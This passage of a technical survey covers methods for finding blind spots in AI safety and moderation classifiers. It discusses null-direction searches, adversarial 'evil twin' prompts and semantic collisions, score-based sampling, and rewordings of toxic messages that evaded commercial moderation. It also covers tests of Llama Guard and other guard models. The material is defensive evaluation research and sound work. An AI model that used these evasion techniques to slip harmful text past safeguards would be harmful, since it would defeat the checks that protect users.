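Every result is a multiple of the gradient, so the matrix has rank one. The result is zero exactly when v is perpendicular to the gradient (∇s · v = 0). SiMEC therefore follows the same tangent directions as the gradient projection in Level Set Traversal, but it chooses among them at random, while the traversal moves toward a target.

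The shortcut saves a lot of computation. Ten tokens with 768 numbers each give 7,680 input numbers, so the matrix is 7,680 by 7,680. The time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of its width, and 7,680³ is about 4.5 × 10^11. A tester who has the gradient can instead draw a random vector and subtract the part parallel to the gradient, which takes tens of thousands of operations.

A classifier with several outputs has slightly fewer null directions. If it returns probabilities for three classes, only two can vary independently, because the three must add up to 1. The rank of g is therefore at most 2, so at least 7,678 of the 7,680 directions are null. Cavanagh and colleagues derive a similar limit for a model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. These predictions all depend on one internal vector of 768 numbers, so a ten-token message still has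 at least 6,912 null directions. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text also have null directions, because they reduce many numbers to a few.

Null directions are so common that a tester learns almost nothing about a classifier by finding one. Even a random direction in 7,680 dimensions typically has only about 1% of its length along the gradient. The tester needs to find a null direction that leads to readable text with a different meaning, and the pullback metric contains no information about meaning.

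The metric is more informative about the directions that change the output. Benfenati and colleagues used its largest eigenvalues to rank the words that most affect a hate-speech classifier, then compared the ranking with the words human annotators had marked as reasons for their labels. The average similarity was 0.707 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.700 for an existing method. That difference is too small to matter, but such a ranking could help a tester choose which tokens to vary.

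### The hate-speech test

Benfenati and colleagues tested SiMEC and SiMExp on a BERT model that classifies text as neutral, offensive or hate speech. They ran each algorithm for 1,000 iterations on eight sentences from a set of 100 that they had generated with ChatGPT. At each iteration, they decoded the changed vectors and used the five most likely tokens to make five new sentences. They then ran the classifier on these sentences and recorded the probability of the class it had originally predicted.

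Some of the sentences decoded from SiMEC changed class, so they had left the level set. In sentences that changed class, the probability of the original class stayed roughly constant over the SiMEC run and was higher than with SiMExp. SiMExp also lowered this probability in sentences that kept their class. The difference was less consistent in a parallel test on eight fill-in-the-blank sentences, where SiMExp lowered the probability of the original answer only when the prediction changed. Benfenati and colleagues present these results as plots and do not count how many sentences changed class.

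Text was slow to process. In a separate sample of 16 sentences drawn from both tasks, 1,000 iterations took an average of 7,089 seconds per sentence, or almost two hours, on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 100 starting prompts would take more than eight days. A small image model took only 339 seconds per image. In that time, a simpler trial-and-error method could produce up to 36,000 digit images, but on average only 19 had enough contrast to be useful, compared with all 1,000 SiMEC images.

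A test this small can show that the procedure runs on text and that the class can change after decoding, but not how often this happens, because all the new sentences came from eight originals. The change could come from drift along the path, the range limit or the decoding, and the experiment does not separate these causes. It also did not include a control for text. A BERT model that fills in likely words would often preserve the class even if the tester skipped SiMEC and simply masked a word, so it is unknown how much the null directions contribute.

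The larger omission for a search for blind spots is that nobody checked whether the new sentences were more or less hateful than the originals. If a replacement turns an insult into a neutral remark, an unchanged answer is an error. The experiment also recorded whether the predicted class stayed the same, not whether the score did.

A tester could make the method usable by scoring each decoded sentence again and discarding those outside a stated tolerance. The second scoring would guarantee the shared score. SiMEC would only suggest candidates, so it would need some advantage over methods that do this with less computation, including sampling directly over tokens, which needs no decoding.

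### Distinct prompts and distinct internal states

The score stops being constant when vectors are decoded into text, and better software cannot prevent this because prompts are isolated points in vector space. A smooth surface of constant score (a level set) passes through the starting prompt, but nothing guarantees that it passes through any other. Similarly, the line y = √2·x passes through (0, 0) on a grid of whole numbers but through no other grid point, because √2 is irrational.

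*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for decoder-only language models, the type behind most chatbots. Such a model summarises a prompt in the internal vector at its last token. If training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, two different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one. The proof shows that the weights that would give both prompts the same vector form a set of zero volume, and that training does not move the model into that set.

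The same reasoning applies to a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. In exact arithmetic, two different token sequences would almost never get the same score, so exact ties between texts arise mainly from rounding or from a tokenizer that discards differences such as capital letters. A family of texts whose scores match within a stated tolerance is therefore more natural to study than a level set, which requires exactly equal scores.

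Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for coincidences in six models. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. Storing the models' weights with only four bits each produced no coincidences either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports a modest number of coincidences, mostly in deeper layers, when the activations rather than the weights are rounded to four bits.

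The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store numbers with finite precision, so the counting argument for scores also applies to stored vectors. If each vector has 768 numbers of 16 bits and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, some prompts of 788 tokens must share exactly the same vector. There is no evidence that readable prompts often do.

If prompts with the same score have different internal vectors, the classifier's final step maps those vectors to the same score. The information needed to tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one may still be present just before that step, so the classifier's owner might be able to repair a blind spot by retraining only the last layer. Retraining might fail if the vectors don't differ in a way that a simple layer can use.

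Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for almost all settings of their weights, GPT-style transformers can produce any output from some continuous input, which need not correspond to text. Vectors for every score should therefore exist even in a classifier that judges all real prompts correctly, so a tester should not treat a vector with a surprising score as evidence of a blind spot. The proof does not provide an efficient way to find such vectors.

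### Different texts that models treat alike

Texts can still be nearly equivalent to a model while looking very different to people. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found garbled strings that lead a language model to respond much as it does to an ordinary prompt. They compared two prompts by measuring the divergence between the replies each produces, where 0 means identical behaviour. For a request to describe how stars form, a garbled version had a divergence of 4.4 from the original, while a readable prompt that GPT-4 inferred from the replies had a divergence of 16.3. Across 100 prompts, their best method came closer to the original than GPT-4 did in 92% of cases.

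Many of these strings keep a key word from the original, such as "stars", so the model's score may be a reasonable response to the meaning that remains. The strings are also of limited use for testing a safety classifier, because people cannot give reliable reference judgments on text they do not understand. Restricting the search to common English words or favouring fluent text did not produce closer matches.

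Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, studied **semantic collisions**, which are pairs of unrelated texts that a language model judges to be similar. A semantic collision is the reverse of an adversarial example. They tested models for four tasks, first with texts that could be nonsensical and then with texts that had to look natural.

| Task | What counts as success | Nonsensical texts | Natural-looking texts |
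|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (Quora questions) | The model accepts an unrelated text as a paraphrase | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Retrieving documents | An irrelevant article rises from below 900th place into the top ten | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Suggesting replies in a chat | The unrelated text ranks first | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Summarising news by selecting sentences | The unrelated text ranks first | 99.4% | 30.4% |

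These models score how similar two texts are, whereas a safety classifier scores how harmful one text is. But if the first text stays fixed, the score depends only on the second, and a collision and a genuine answer both score high. On the Quora questions, the nonsensical texts scored higher on average (0.98) than real paraphrases (0.90). These collisions show under-sensitivity in actual text, so there are no vectors to decode. The rates come from a deliberate search with full access to the models, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would write such texts.

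Song and colleagues checked whether the texts were unrelated using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that runs from −1 to 1. Quora paraphrases averaged 0.68, the nonsensical collisions −0.17 and the natural-looking ones −0.09. The gap is large, but BERTScore relies on a language model, so human labels would have been stronger evidence.

Discarding text to which a language model assigns low probability removes the nonsensical collisions while rejecting almost no real text. It works less well on natural-looking collisions. A filter strict enough to catch 90% of them also rejected 20.5% of real text in the Quora data and 94.9% in a second paraphrase dataset.

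Collisions also depended heavily on the model. In the second dataset, 64.5% of the nonsensical collisions and 41.4% of the natural-looking ones still worked on a BERT model that differed only in the random seed for its final training. None worked on RoBERTa, which was pretrained separately. If an owner finds two unrelated texts with the same score, scoring both with a classifier built on a different base model can therefore help show whether the match is specific to the original classifier.

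## Sampling prompts score by score

Gradient methods start from one example and move away from it, so their results depend on the starting point and do not show how common an error is. Sampling methods aim to draw a representative set of inputs at every score. If a classifier misjudges 30 of 200 texts drawn at random from those with one score, it probably misjudges about 15% of all texts with that score. This estimate holds only for the collection the tester sampled, and the hardest choice in this approach is which collection to use.

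### The output distribution

The output distribution is a count of how many inputs in a defined space receive each score. If Ω is the space of inputs and f(x) is the score of input x, the count at score z is

ρ(z) = Σ δ(z − f(x)), summed over every x in Ω

where δ is 1 when its argument is zero and 0 otherwise. In practice, testers sort scores into narrow bins, so each bin holds a same-score family.

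A computer can score every input when the input space is small. Random sampling from a large space finds only the scores that many inputs receive. If one input in 10^12 receives a certain score, a million random draws will almost certainly miss it.

Physicists have the same problem when they count how many arrangements of a material have each energy. Fugao Wang and David Landau published a solution in 2001, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, adapted to neural networks. The sampler keeps an estimate of the count in each bin and uses it to steer away from crowded bins:

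1. Choose a starting input. Give every bin the same estimated count, and set a separate visit counter for each bin to zero.
2. Propose a small edit, such as a new value for one pixel.
3. Accept the edit if it leads to a bin with an equal or lower estimated count. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the old bin's estimate divided by the new bin's.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current bin by a factor greater than 1, and add one to that bin's visit counter.
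5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are roughly even. Then reset the visit counters, replace the factor with its square root, and begin another round with these finer adjustments.

For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 inputs have a low score and 100 have a high one, and that a proposed edit is equally likely to lead to any input. At first the sampler spends most of its time in the low-score bin. Each visit raises the estimate of that bin's size, which makes the sampler less likely to accept later moves into it. Once the estimates reach a ratio of 9 to 1, the sampler accepts one in nine proposed moves from high to low. Such moves are 90% of proposals from the high bin, so it leaves that bin on 10% of steps. It also leaves the low bin on 10% of steps, because 10% of proposals there lead to a high score and it accepts all of them. It therefore spends equal time in both bins. The estimates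 give the bins' relative sizes, and the sampler collects plenty of examples from the smaller one.

### Why random edits are not enough

Random edits work badly on a trained network, because a random change to a meaningless image nearly always gives another meaningless image. Liu and colleagues use gradients to propose edits likely to lead to less crowded scores, and they correct for this preference in the acceptance rule. They tested the method on a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones with 97.8% accuracy, using the sum z before the sigmoid as the score. With random edits, the sampler covered only scores from −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. With gradients, it covered −55 to 18 in two rounds.

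To check the counts, the researchers used black-and-white images of 25 pixels. There are only 2^25, or about 34 million, such images, so they could score them all. The sampled distribution matched the true one almost exactly.

The counts for full-size digits are less trustworthy. The most common scores were around −55, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a score of 18 was rarer by a factor of e^5500. That is impossible because there are only 256^784 images of this size, or about e^4347, so even a score that only one image received could not be that rare. The sampler had evidently not converged for high scores. Liu and colleagues do not prove that it converges, and they drew no conclusions about a larger network, ResNet-18, because that run was still converging.

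Results in *MCMC for multi-modal distributions* (2025) also suggest caution about large spaces. A parallel version of Wang-Landau sampling worked well on the Ising model, a standard grid of interacting magnets, but scaled very poorly with the number of dimensions in a statistical mixture model. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) applies Wang-Landau sampling to neural networks, but counts settings of a network's weights instead of its inputs.

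### OmniInput: from counts to error rates

A tester cannot tell from an output distribution alone whether the scores are right. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds human labels in a method called OmniInput. A sampler estimates how many inputs fall in each score bin and supplies examples. People then label a sample from each bin, and the tester combines the results, weighting each bin by its estimated number of inputs.

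The weighting can change the estimated precision a lot. Suppose a safety classifier flags 1,000 texts, of which 900 score just above the threshold and 100 score much higher. People label 50 texts from each group and find that 10% of the first sample and 80% of the second are harmful. The unweighted mean of these precisions is 45%. But the first group contains about 90 harmful texts and the second about 80, so about 170 of the 1,000 flagged texts, or 17%, are harmful.

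In general, if r(z) is the share of texts in a bin that are truly harmful, the precision above a threshold λ is

precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over all bins with z ≥ λ

Raising the threshold to exclude the group of 900 would increase precision from 17% to 80%, but the classifier would then miss 90 of the 170 harmful texts. A tester can estimate how much harmful text the classifier misses in the same way, by labelling texts below the threshold and adding up r(z)ρ(z) there. Calculating recall, the share of all harmful texts that the classifier catches, requires the total number of harmful texts. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate recall only up to an unknown constant, which is enough to compare thresholds.

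The researchers replaced Wang-Landau with another technique from physics, parallel tempering with histogram reweighting, which runs searches weighted towards some scores and then corrects the counts for that weighting. They checked it on sequences of eight digits, using a small language model trained to produce sequences whose digits add up to a multiple of 30. There are 10^8 possible sequences, so they could enumerate them all. The estimated number of sequences and the estimated precision in each bin were very close to the true values. This is good evidence that the sampling and weighting work in a small space. The check does not test human labelling, where annotators may disagree, because arithmetic determines the right answer.

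When one bin is far larger than the others, its precision almost entirely determines the weighted average. A bin with few inputs may have a high error rate that barely affects the total, so someone looking for blind spots needs each bin's precision as well as the overall figure.

### Strings of positive keywords

Liu and colleagues also applied OmniInput to a sentiment classifier. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 91% accuracy on the test set. They then sampled from all possible strings of exactly 66 tokens and sorted the samples into 15 bins of about 200 each. They also sampled from strings of ten tokens, a typical length for the reviews.

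The strings with strongly positive scores were lists of unrelated words that included a few words of praise. One was "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier's score depends mainly on positive keywords and only a little on grammar. They drew this conclusion from reading the samples, and keywords may matter less in a normal sentence, where other words provide more evidence.

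It is also debatable whether these scores are errors. The classifier learned to separate good reviews from bad ones and had no label for text that is not a review. Words such as "brave" and "vivid" are reasonable grounds for choosing "positive" when the only other option is "negative".

### Almost all strings are gibberish

OmniInput gives every string equal weight, but almost all token strings are gibberish that no user would send, so a sample of 200 strings from one bin may contain no readable text. The digit experiment had this problem. Real digits scored between −20 and 12, but the researchers found no recognisable digits among hundreds of sampled images, including images in that range.

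For a safety classifier, the equal weighting could make precision useless as a measure. People would judge most random strings harmless, so almost any classifier that flagged some of them would have a precision close to zero over the whole space. Its owner could raise precision by training it to give gibberish a low score, without fixing any errors on readable prompts.

Samples of gibberish can still suggest what to test next. If a safety classifier gave high scores to random strings containing a certain word, the tester could put that word into ordinary, harmless sentences and check whether they also scored high. Some garbled text also matters in itself, because Melamed and colleagues found strings that make a language model respond much as it does to a normal prompt. But estimating error rates in real use requires a more realistic space of inputs.

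### Bayes-TrEx: sampling from realistic data

One way to get realistic inputs is to sample from a model of the data. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, look for inputs that are likely under such a model and that also receive a chosen confidence c from the classifier:

p(x | f(x) = c) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = c | x)

The first factor, p(x), measures how realistic the input is. The second is zero unless the confidence is exactly c, so a sampler would almost never find a match and would get no guidance from near misses. Booth and colleagues therefore replace the second factor with a bell curve of width 0.05 around c, which widens the level set into a family of inputs with nearly the same score. An input that misses c by 0.05 gets 61% of the weight of an exact match, and one that misses by 0.15 gets about 1%.

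They tested classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs of clothing, and computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. For the digits and clothing, they trained image generators that turn a short list of random numbers into a picture. The sampler changes the numbers, and the generator keeps the picture realistic. For the scenes, they wrote their own rules for placing the objects.

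The sampler usually came close to its target. When the target was a digit that the classifier rated equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, the average confidence in each was 0.49. The sampler did less well when the target was a scene that the classifier rated certain to contain two blue spheres. The average confidence there was 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Bayes-TrEx can find confident errors without human labels if the tester leaves one class out of the data model. For example, if the rules never place a sphere in a scene, any scene that the classifier confidently labels as containing a sphere is an error. In one case, the classifier was 97.1% confident that a scene of cubes and cylinders contained a sphere. Removing a small red cylinder lowered its confidence to 0.1%. Someone testing a safety classifier could use a generator limited to harmless subjects, such as cooking, and sample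 texts with high scores. Every such text would be a false alarm, as long as the generator stayed on those subjects.

Bayes-TrEx found cases that ordinary test sets lacked. Among 10,000 test images of digits, the classifier rated only 12 as about equally likely to be either of two digits. Those 12 covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs, while Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38. Of the 84 apparent confident errors in the test set, 60 were due to wrong labels.

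Comparing models at a single level of confidence can also reverse their ranking. Booth and colleagues compared two versions of a digit classifier trained on photographs of house numbers, one of which had also been adapted to handwriting. The adapted version was more accurate on handwritten digits overall, at 71% against 61%. For each classifier, they also generated 100 images that it labelled with high confidence. The adapted version labelled 72% of its images correctly, compared with 80% for the original. With 100 images each, the eight-point gap could be chance, but the test shows how a classifier can be more accurate overall and still less reliable when its confidence is high.

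If a sampler finds few or no inputs with a given score, either those inputs are rare or the sampler has failed. Booth and colleagues faced this question when their sampler, using the sharper of their image generators, rarely found ambiguous digits. They then trained a classifier to be uncertain between two neighbouring digits on every image. The same sampler succeeded for all ten pairs, so the earlier result probably reflected the original classifier's behaviour rather than a fault in the sampler. A similar check would help anyone who searches for harmful prompts that a text classifier scores low and finds none.

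The sampler cannot find blind spots on subjects the generator never writes about. Booth and colleagues also say that their method works only with short lists of generator inputs, and they leave it to later work to estimate how much of a level set the samples cover. All their experiments used images.

### Model-diff: counting where two models disagree

A language model can define a realistic space of text directly, because it assigns a probability to every string. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such a space to compare two language models. It accepts only strings whose negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable text, falls within a chosen low range. The range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because the most probable strings tend to repeat the same words.

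To compare models A and B, the tester samples strings uniformly from A's range and has both models evaluate each one. The tester then subtracts B's value from A's for each string and counts how many strings have each difference. The tester repeats the process with strings from B's range.

The two sets of counts need a common scale because the two models' ranges contain different numbers of strings. Model-diff therefore divides each set of counts by the number of sampled strings that fall within both ranges. In one of the paper's examples, the tester draws 100 strings from A's range, and 80 of them also lie in B's. B assigns 60 of the 100 a lower probability than A does and 40 a higher one. The tester then draws 300 strings from B's range, and 200 of them also lie in A's. A assigns 150 of the 300 a lower probability than B does and 150 a higher one. Dividing the first two counts by 80 and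 the last two by 200 gives 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. This is a ratio of 3 : 2 : 3 : 3, the same as that of the true counts in the example.

Liu and colleagues checked the method on the same 10^8 digit sequences. The sampled ratio was 1 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, and the true ratio was 1 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73. They then compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2 on strings of 100 tokens. Strings from the medium model to which the small model assigned a lower probability outnumbered the reverse by about 30 to 1. With 25 tokens, the two counts were almost equal, so the comparison depends heavily on text length.

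The owner of a safety classifier could adapt this design to compare two versions before an update. A language model would supply the texts, and the tester would count how many texts had each difference between the two versions' scores. The tester would first label the texts that receive opposite verdicts, because one version must be wrong about each of them. The comparison would not reveal errors that both versions make, and such errors are likely if the versions were trained on the same data.

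### Which inputs are realistic for a safety classifier?

No published work appears to apply gradient-based Wang-Landau sampling, OmniInput, Bayes-TrEx or Model-diff to a safety classifier. Recent work on rare behaviour in language models comes close and helps clarify the choice of input space. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) separates the range of prompts that might lead to harm from the range of replies a model might give to one prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly separates methods that vary the input from methods that vary the completion.

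A classifier that checks replies takes the main model's output as its input, so the main model is the right source of test replies, with each reply weighted by how likely the model is to write it. A classifier that checks prompts has no equivalent source, because people write the prompts. The tester has to rely on past prompts or on a language model that imitates them.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to sample realistic text with rare scores. The sampler cuts a story at some point, has the language model write a new ending, and then keeps or rejects it. It favours endings with unusual scores, drawing a story with score φ in proportion to e^(−λφ) times its normal probability, where λ sets the strength and direction of the preference. The researchers combine runs with different values of λ and reweight the results to estimate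 how often each score occurs in normal use. They studied readability and probability in a small model trained on children's stories, but the method works with any score calculated from the text, including a safety classifier's.

### The nearest test with a safety classifier

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Tulane University, did use a safety classifier. It estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a story that scores above a high threshold on ToxiGuardrail, a classifier for toxic text.

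The sampler writes many stories in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into bins. It sorts them by the model's internal activity at first, because a few words rarely show how a story will turn out, and by toxicity score later. After each sorting, it copies some stories and drops others so that each bin has roughly the same number, while preserving the bin's total weight. For example, if a bin contains one story with a weight of 0.01, the sampler might replace it with four copies that each have a weight of 0.0025 and continue differently. At the end, the estimated probability is the total weight of the stories that score above the threshold.

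For one prompt, about a million ordinary samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10^−5 for such a story. At that rate, a run of 14,336 ordinary samples would contain 0.18 of these stories on average, so about 84% of runs would find none. With the most efficient version of the new sampler, only 2.9% of runs of that size found none, and the estimates from 40 runs averaged 1.29 × 10^−5.

This advance is smaller than it appears from those figures. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10^−5, which is larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run is unreliable. Judged by this variation, the sampler was about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. The reference figure is also uncertain, because a million samples at that rate contain only about 13 high-scoring stories.

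The owner can change the threshold without sampling again. In a test with another prompt, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the stories they already had. Three versions of their sampler that used internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. The method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to steer text towards one chosen target, gave an estimate 61% too low.

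The experiment used the ToxiGuardrail classifier to measure toxicity and did not test the classifier itself. If ToxiGuardrail overlooks some kind of toxic story, the estimate leaves out those stories. To test the classifier, the researchers would have needed people to label stories from every range of scores, including the low ones.

### Sampling real texts by score

An owner with enough real texts can apply OmniInput's weighting without a special sampler. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose this for social media platforms, which EU law requires to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. If 2 posts in 1,000 contain hate speech, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about two examples, far too few to estimate recall. Wei and colleagues use a classifier to sort posts into groups, have people label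 a sample from each, and weight the results by group size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. They applied the method to part of Reddit.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measures the benefit on a different task, finding paragraphs about wages. It draws 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups and repeats this 1,000 times. Average recall was about 0.95 with both this method and simple random sampling, but sampling by score group reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. It reduced the spread of the precision estimates only from 0.045 to 0.036.

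Using real texts avoids gibberish but leaves out kinds of prompt that nobody has sent yet. A representative sample of real or generated texts can also miss a small group of harmful texts to which the classifier wrongly gives low scores. If one in 1,000 low-scoring texts belongs to such a group, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

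## Rewordings that should keep the score and edits that should change it

Sampling requires people to label every text in the sample. A tester who already has a labelled text can create more tests from it by making edits that have a predictable effect on the correct label. For example, rewording a threat politely leaves it a threat, but adding a negation in the right place can make it harmless. The tester already knows what the verdict should be after each edit, so nobody has to label the new text.

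### A rule in place of a label

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output is hard to know in advance. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *MTTM*, the tester runs the program on an input and on a changed version of it, then checks the two outputs against a metamorphic relation, a rule that states how the outputs should relate.

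Two such rules matter for safety classifiers. Let V(x) be the verdict on a text x, r a rewording that keeps the meaning, and e a small edit that reverses whether the text is harmful. Then

V(r(x)) = V(x) and V(e(x)) ≠ V(x)

The rewordings test for over-sensitivity and the edits test for under-sensitivity. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) gives an example of such an edit, in which a user shows a model a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge. The question "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes it unsafe. A rewording such as "Is it all right to stand behind the railing?" should receive the same verdict as the original question.

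If a classifier's verdicts on a pair of texts break the rule, at least one verdict is wrong, but both may be wrong even when the rule holds. A classifier that labels every text "safe" passes every rewording test and fails every test with an edit that should change the verdict, so only the second kind of test can expose under-sensitivity. Chen, Ji and Evans found, using synonyms and antonyms, that training a model on the first kind alone can make it worse at the second.

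Rewording tests start with texts that mean the same and compare their scores, which is the reverse of a same-score search. If a small edit reverses a text's meaning but leaves its score unchanged, the original and edited texts form a same-score pair without a search. But these texts are nearly identical, so a tester who relies on such edits will not find very different texts that share a score.

### Small edits that reverse the label

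In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) were the first to use such edits systematically to test hate-speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They then wrote 29 tests, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless ones, and made each harmless text by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, they changed "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each label, and the final collection has 3,728 texts.

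One test uses negation to turn a hateful phrase into a harmless one, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. Two classifiers built on BERT correctly labelled only 12.8% and 12.0% of these texts as harmless, and Google's Perspective service 3.8%. Perspective flagged at least 95% of the texts in each test of explicit insults and threats, so negation can rarely have changed its label. Under-sensitivity to a change in meaning can therefore cause many false alarms as well as missed harm.

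The fourth system, SiftNinja, labelled 96.2% of the negated phrases correctly, but it caught only 9.0% of the hateful texts in the whole collection. It did well on negation because it labelled almost everything harmless. Testers should therefore count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both texts right.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Later evidence suggests that the weaknesses persisted. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on group names to predict hate speech. They flagged too many posts that argued against hate and missed hate expressed in coded language.

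Researchers have since built similar pairs for newer systems. *SafetyPairs* (2025) used an image-editing model to change only the feature that makes a picture unsafe, and more than 1,500 pairs were checked by hand. These pictures were consistently harder for guard models to classify. The SameFact benchmark applies the same idea to AI agents.

Such pairs can also serve as training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* traces the idea to 2020 work by Kaushik and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues, who made small edits to texts to reverse their labels. Its training data include a pair for every subcategory of harm, with harmless versions based on realistic purposes such as journalism or medicine. These harmless prompts resemble what users write more closely than one-word edits do. But they differ from their harmful counterparts in several ways, so an unchanged score does not show which difference the classifier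 missed.

A classifier that passes one of these tests may still have weaknesses that no test covers. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because the people they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful. The method works only when people agree on how an edit changes the label, so it excludes many borderline texts.

### Rewordings of flagged messages

Wang and colleagues built a test from rewordings alone. They read 2,000 real messages, of which 1,476 were toxic, and found 121 that their writers had altered to avoid moderation. They derived eleven rules from these, at the level of characters, words and sentences. Every rule assumes that an altered toxic message is still toxic. Annotators rated a sample of the altered messages at 4.5 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.1 for realism.

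The researchers altered only messages that a system had already flagged, then measured how often the system missed the new version. With the most effective rule for each system, Google's service missed 83.9% of the altered messages and Huawei's missed 82.5%. These are the worst of many results, and other rules produced no errors on some systems.

They then retrained a BERT classifier with 300 of the messages it had missed. Its error rate had ranged from 12.0% to 81.4% depending on the kind of alteration, and retraining reduced that range to 0% to 5.9%, while accuracy on the original test data held up. However, all 300 messages were toxic. A classifier that had learned to flag any altered text would do equally well on this test, and the researchers would have needed altered harmless messages to rule that out.

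### Six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos applied the rewording test to guard models in November 2025. They tested a smaller and a larger version of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each guard scored a chatbot's replies from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5.

The researchers started with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for studying implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, generated replies to these prompts and then several rewordings of each reply. The same model checked whether each rewording kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that failed this check.

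Their main measure was the **label flip rate**, the share of original replies for which at least one rewording changes the verdict. They calculated it separately for three groups of replies. Before retraining, the results for the six models were:

| Score of the original reply | Group | Label flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Confidently unsafe | 35.7% to 75.0% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Ambiguous | 23.6% to 83.3% |
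| 0.75 to 1 | Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.80% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. Flips in the other two groups require a change of at least 0.25.

They also wrote two sets of rewordings by hand, one for declining to answer and one for agreeing with the user. A high average score on a rewording can hide rare but extreme failures. For example, the larger Llama Guard gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.976, but after at least one prompt it scored this reply 0.988 lower than a standard refusal.

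### Retraining for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all rewordings of a reply the same score. For each set of n rewordings with scores p₁ to pₙ, they calculated a single target p̂ and adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

The training uses no human labels, so this formula doesn't distinguish a correct score from an incorrect one. A model that gave every text a score of 0.99 would have zero loss. What the model learns therefore depends on how the researchers choose the target.

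Training a model to give every rewording the average score can make it more consistent, but it can do so by moving all the scores towards "safe". Suppose five rewordings of a reply score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Three of them fall below the threshold for "safe", but the average, 0.55, is above it, so training pulls all five towards a "safe" verdict. In the experiment, averaging often produced the lowest flip rates, but it pushed scores upwards and reduced accuracy. Some models no longer rated any reply confidently unsafe. Using the median also reduced accuracy.

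Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target that depends on the shape of the distribution:

1. Convert each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid function.
2. Use the quartiles of the converted scores to check whether they have a long tail on one side.
3. If a few scores are unusually high, set the target low, for example at the 25th percentile. If a few are unusually low, set it high, for example at the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, set it slightly below the middle, for example at the 40th percentile.

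In the example, the two high scores form a tail, so the target is 0.30 and training pulls all five scores towards "unsafe". The researchers call this method conservative, but it can have the opposite effect. For scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the average is 0.45, which counts as unsafe, while their rule gives a target of 0.70, which counts as safe. If the two low scores were correct, training would teach the model to miss the harm.

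The retraining took only four passes through the data on a single graphics processor and added few weights. The researchers' summary flip rate, averaged over the six models, fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot replies with human labels, rose for five of the six models, and by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all six. The 2.5% improvement they report is relative to the original accuracy.

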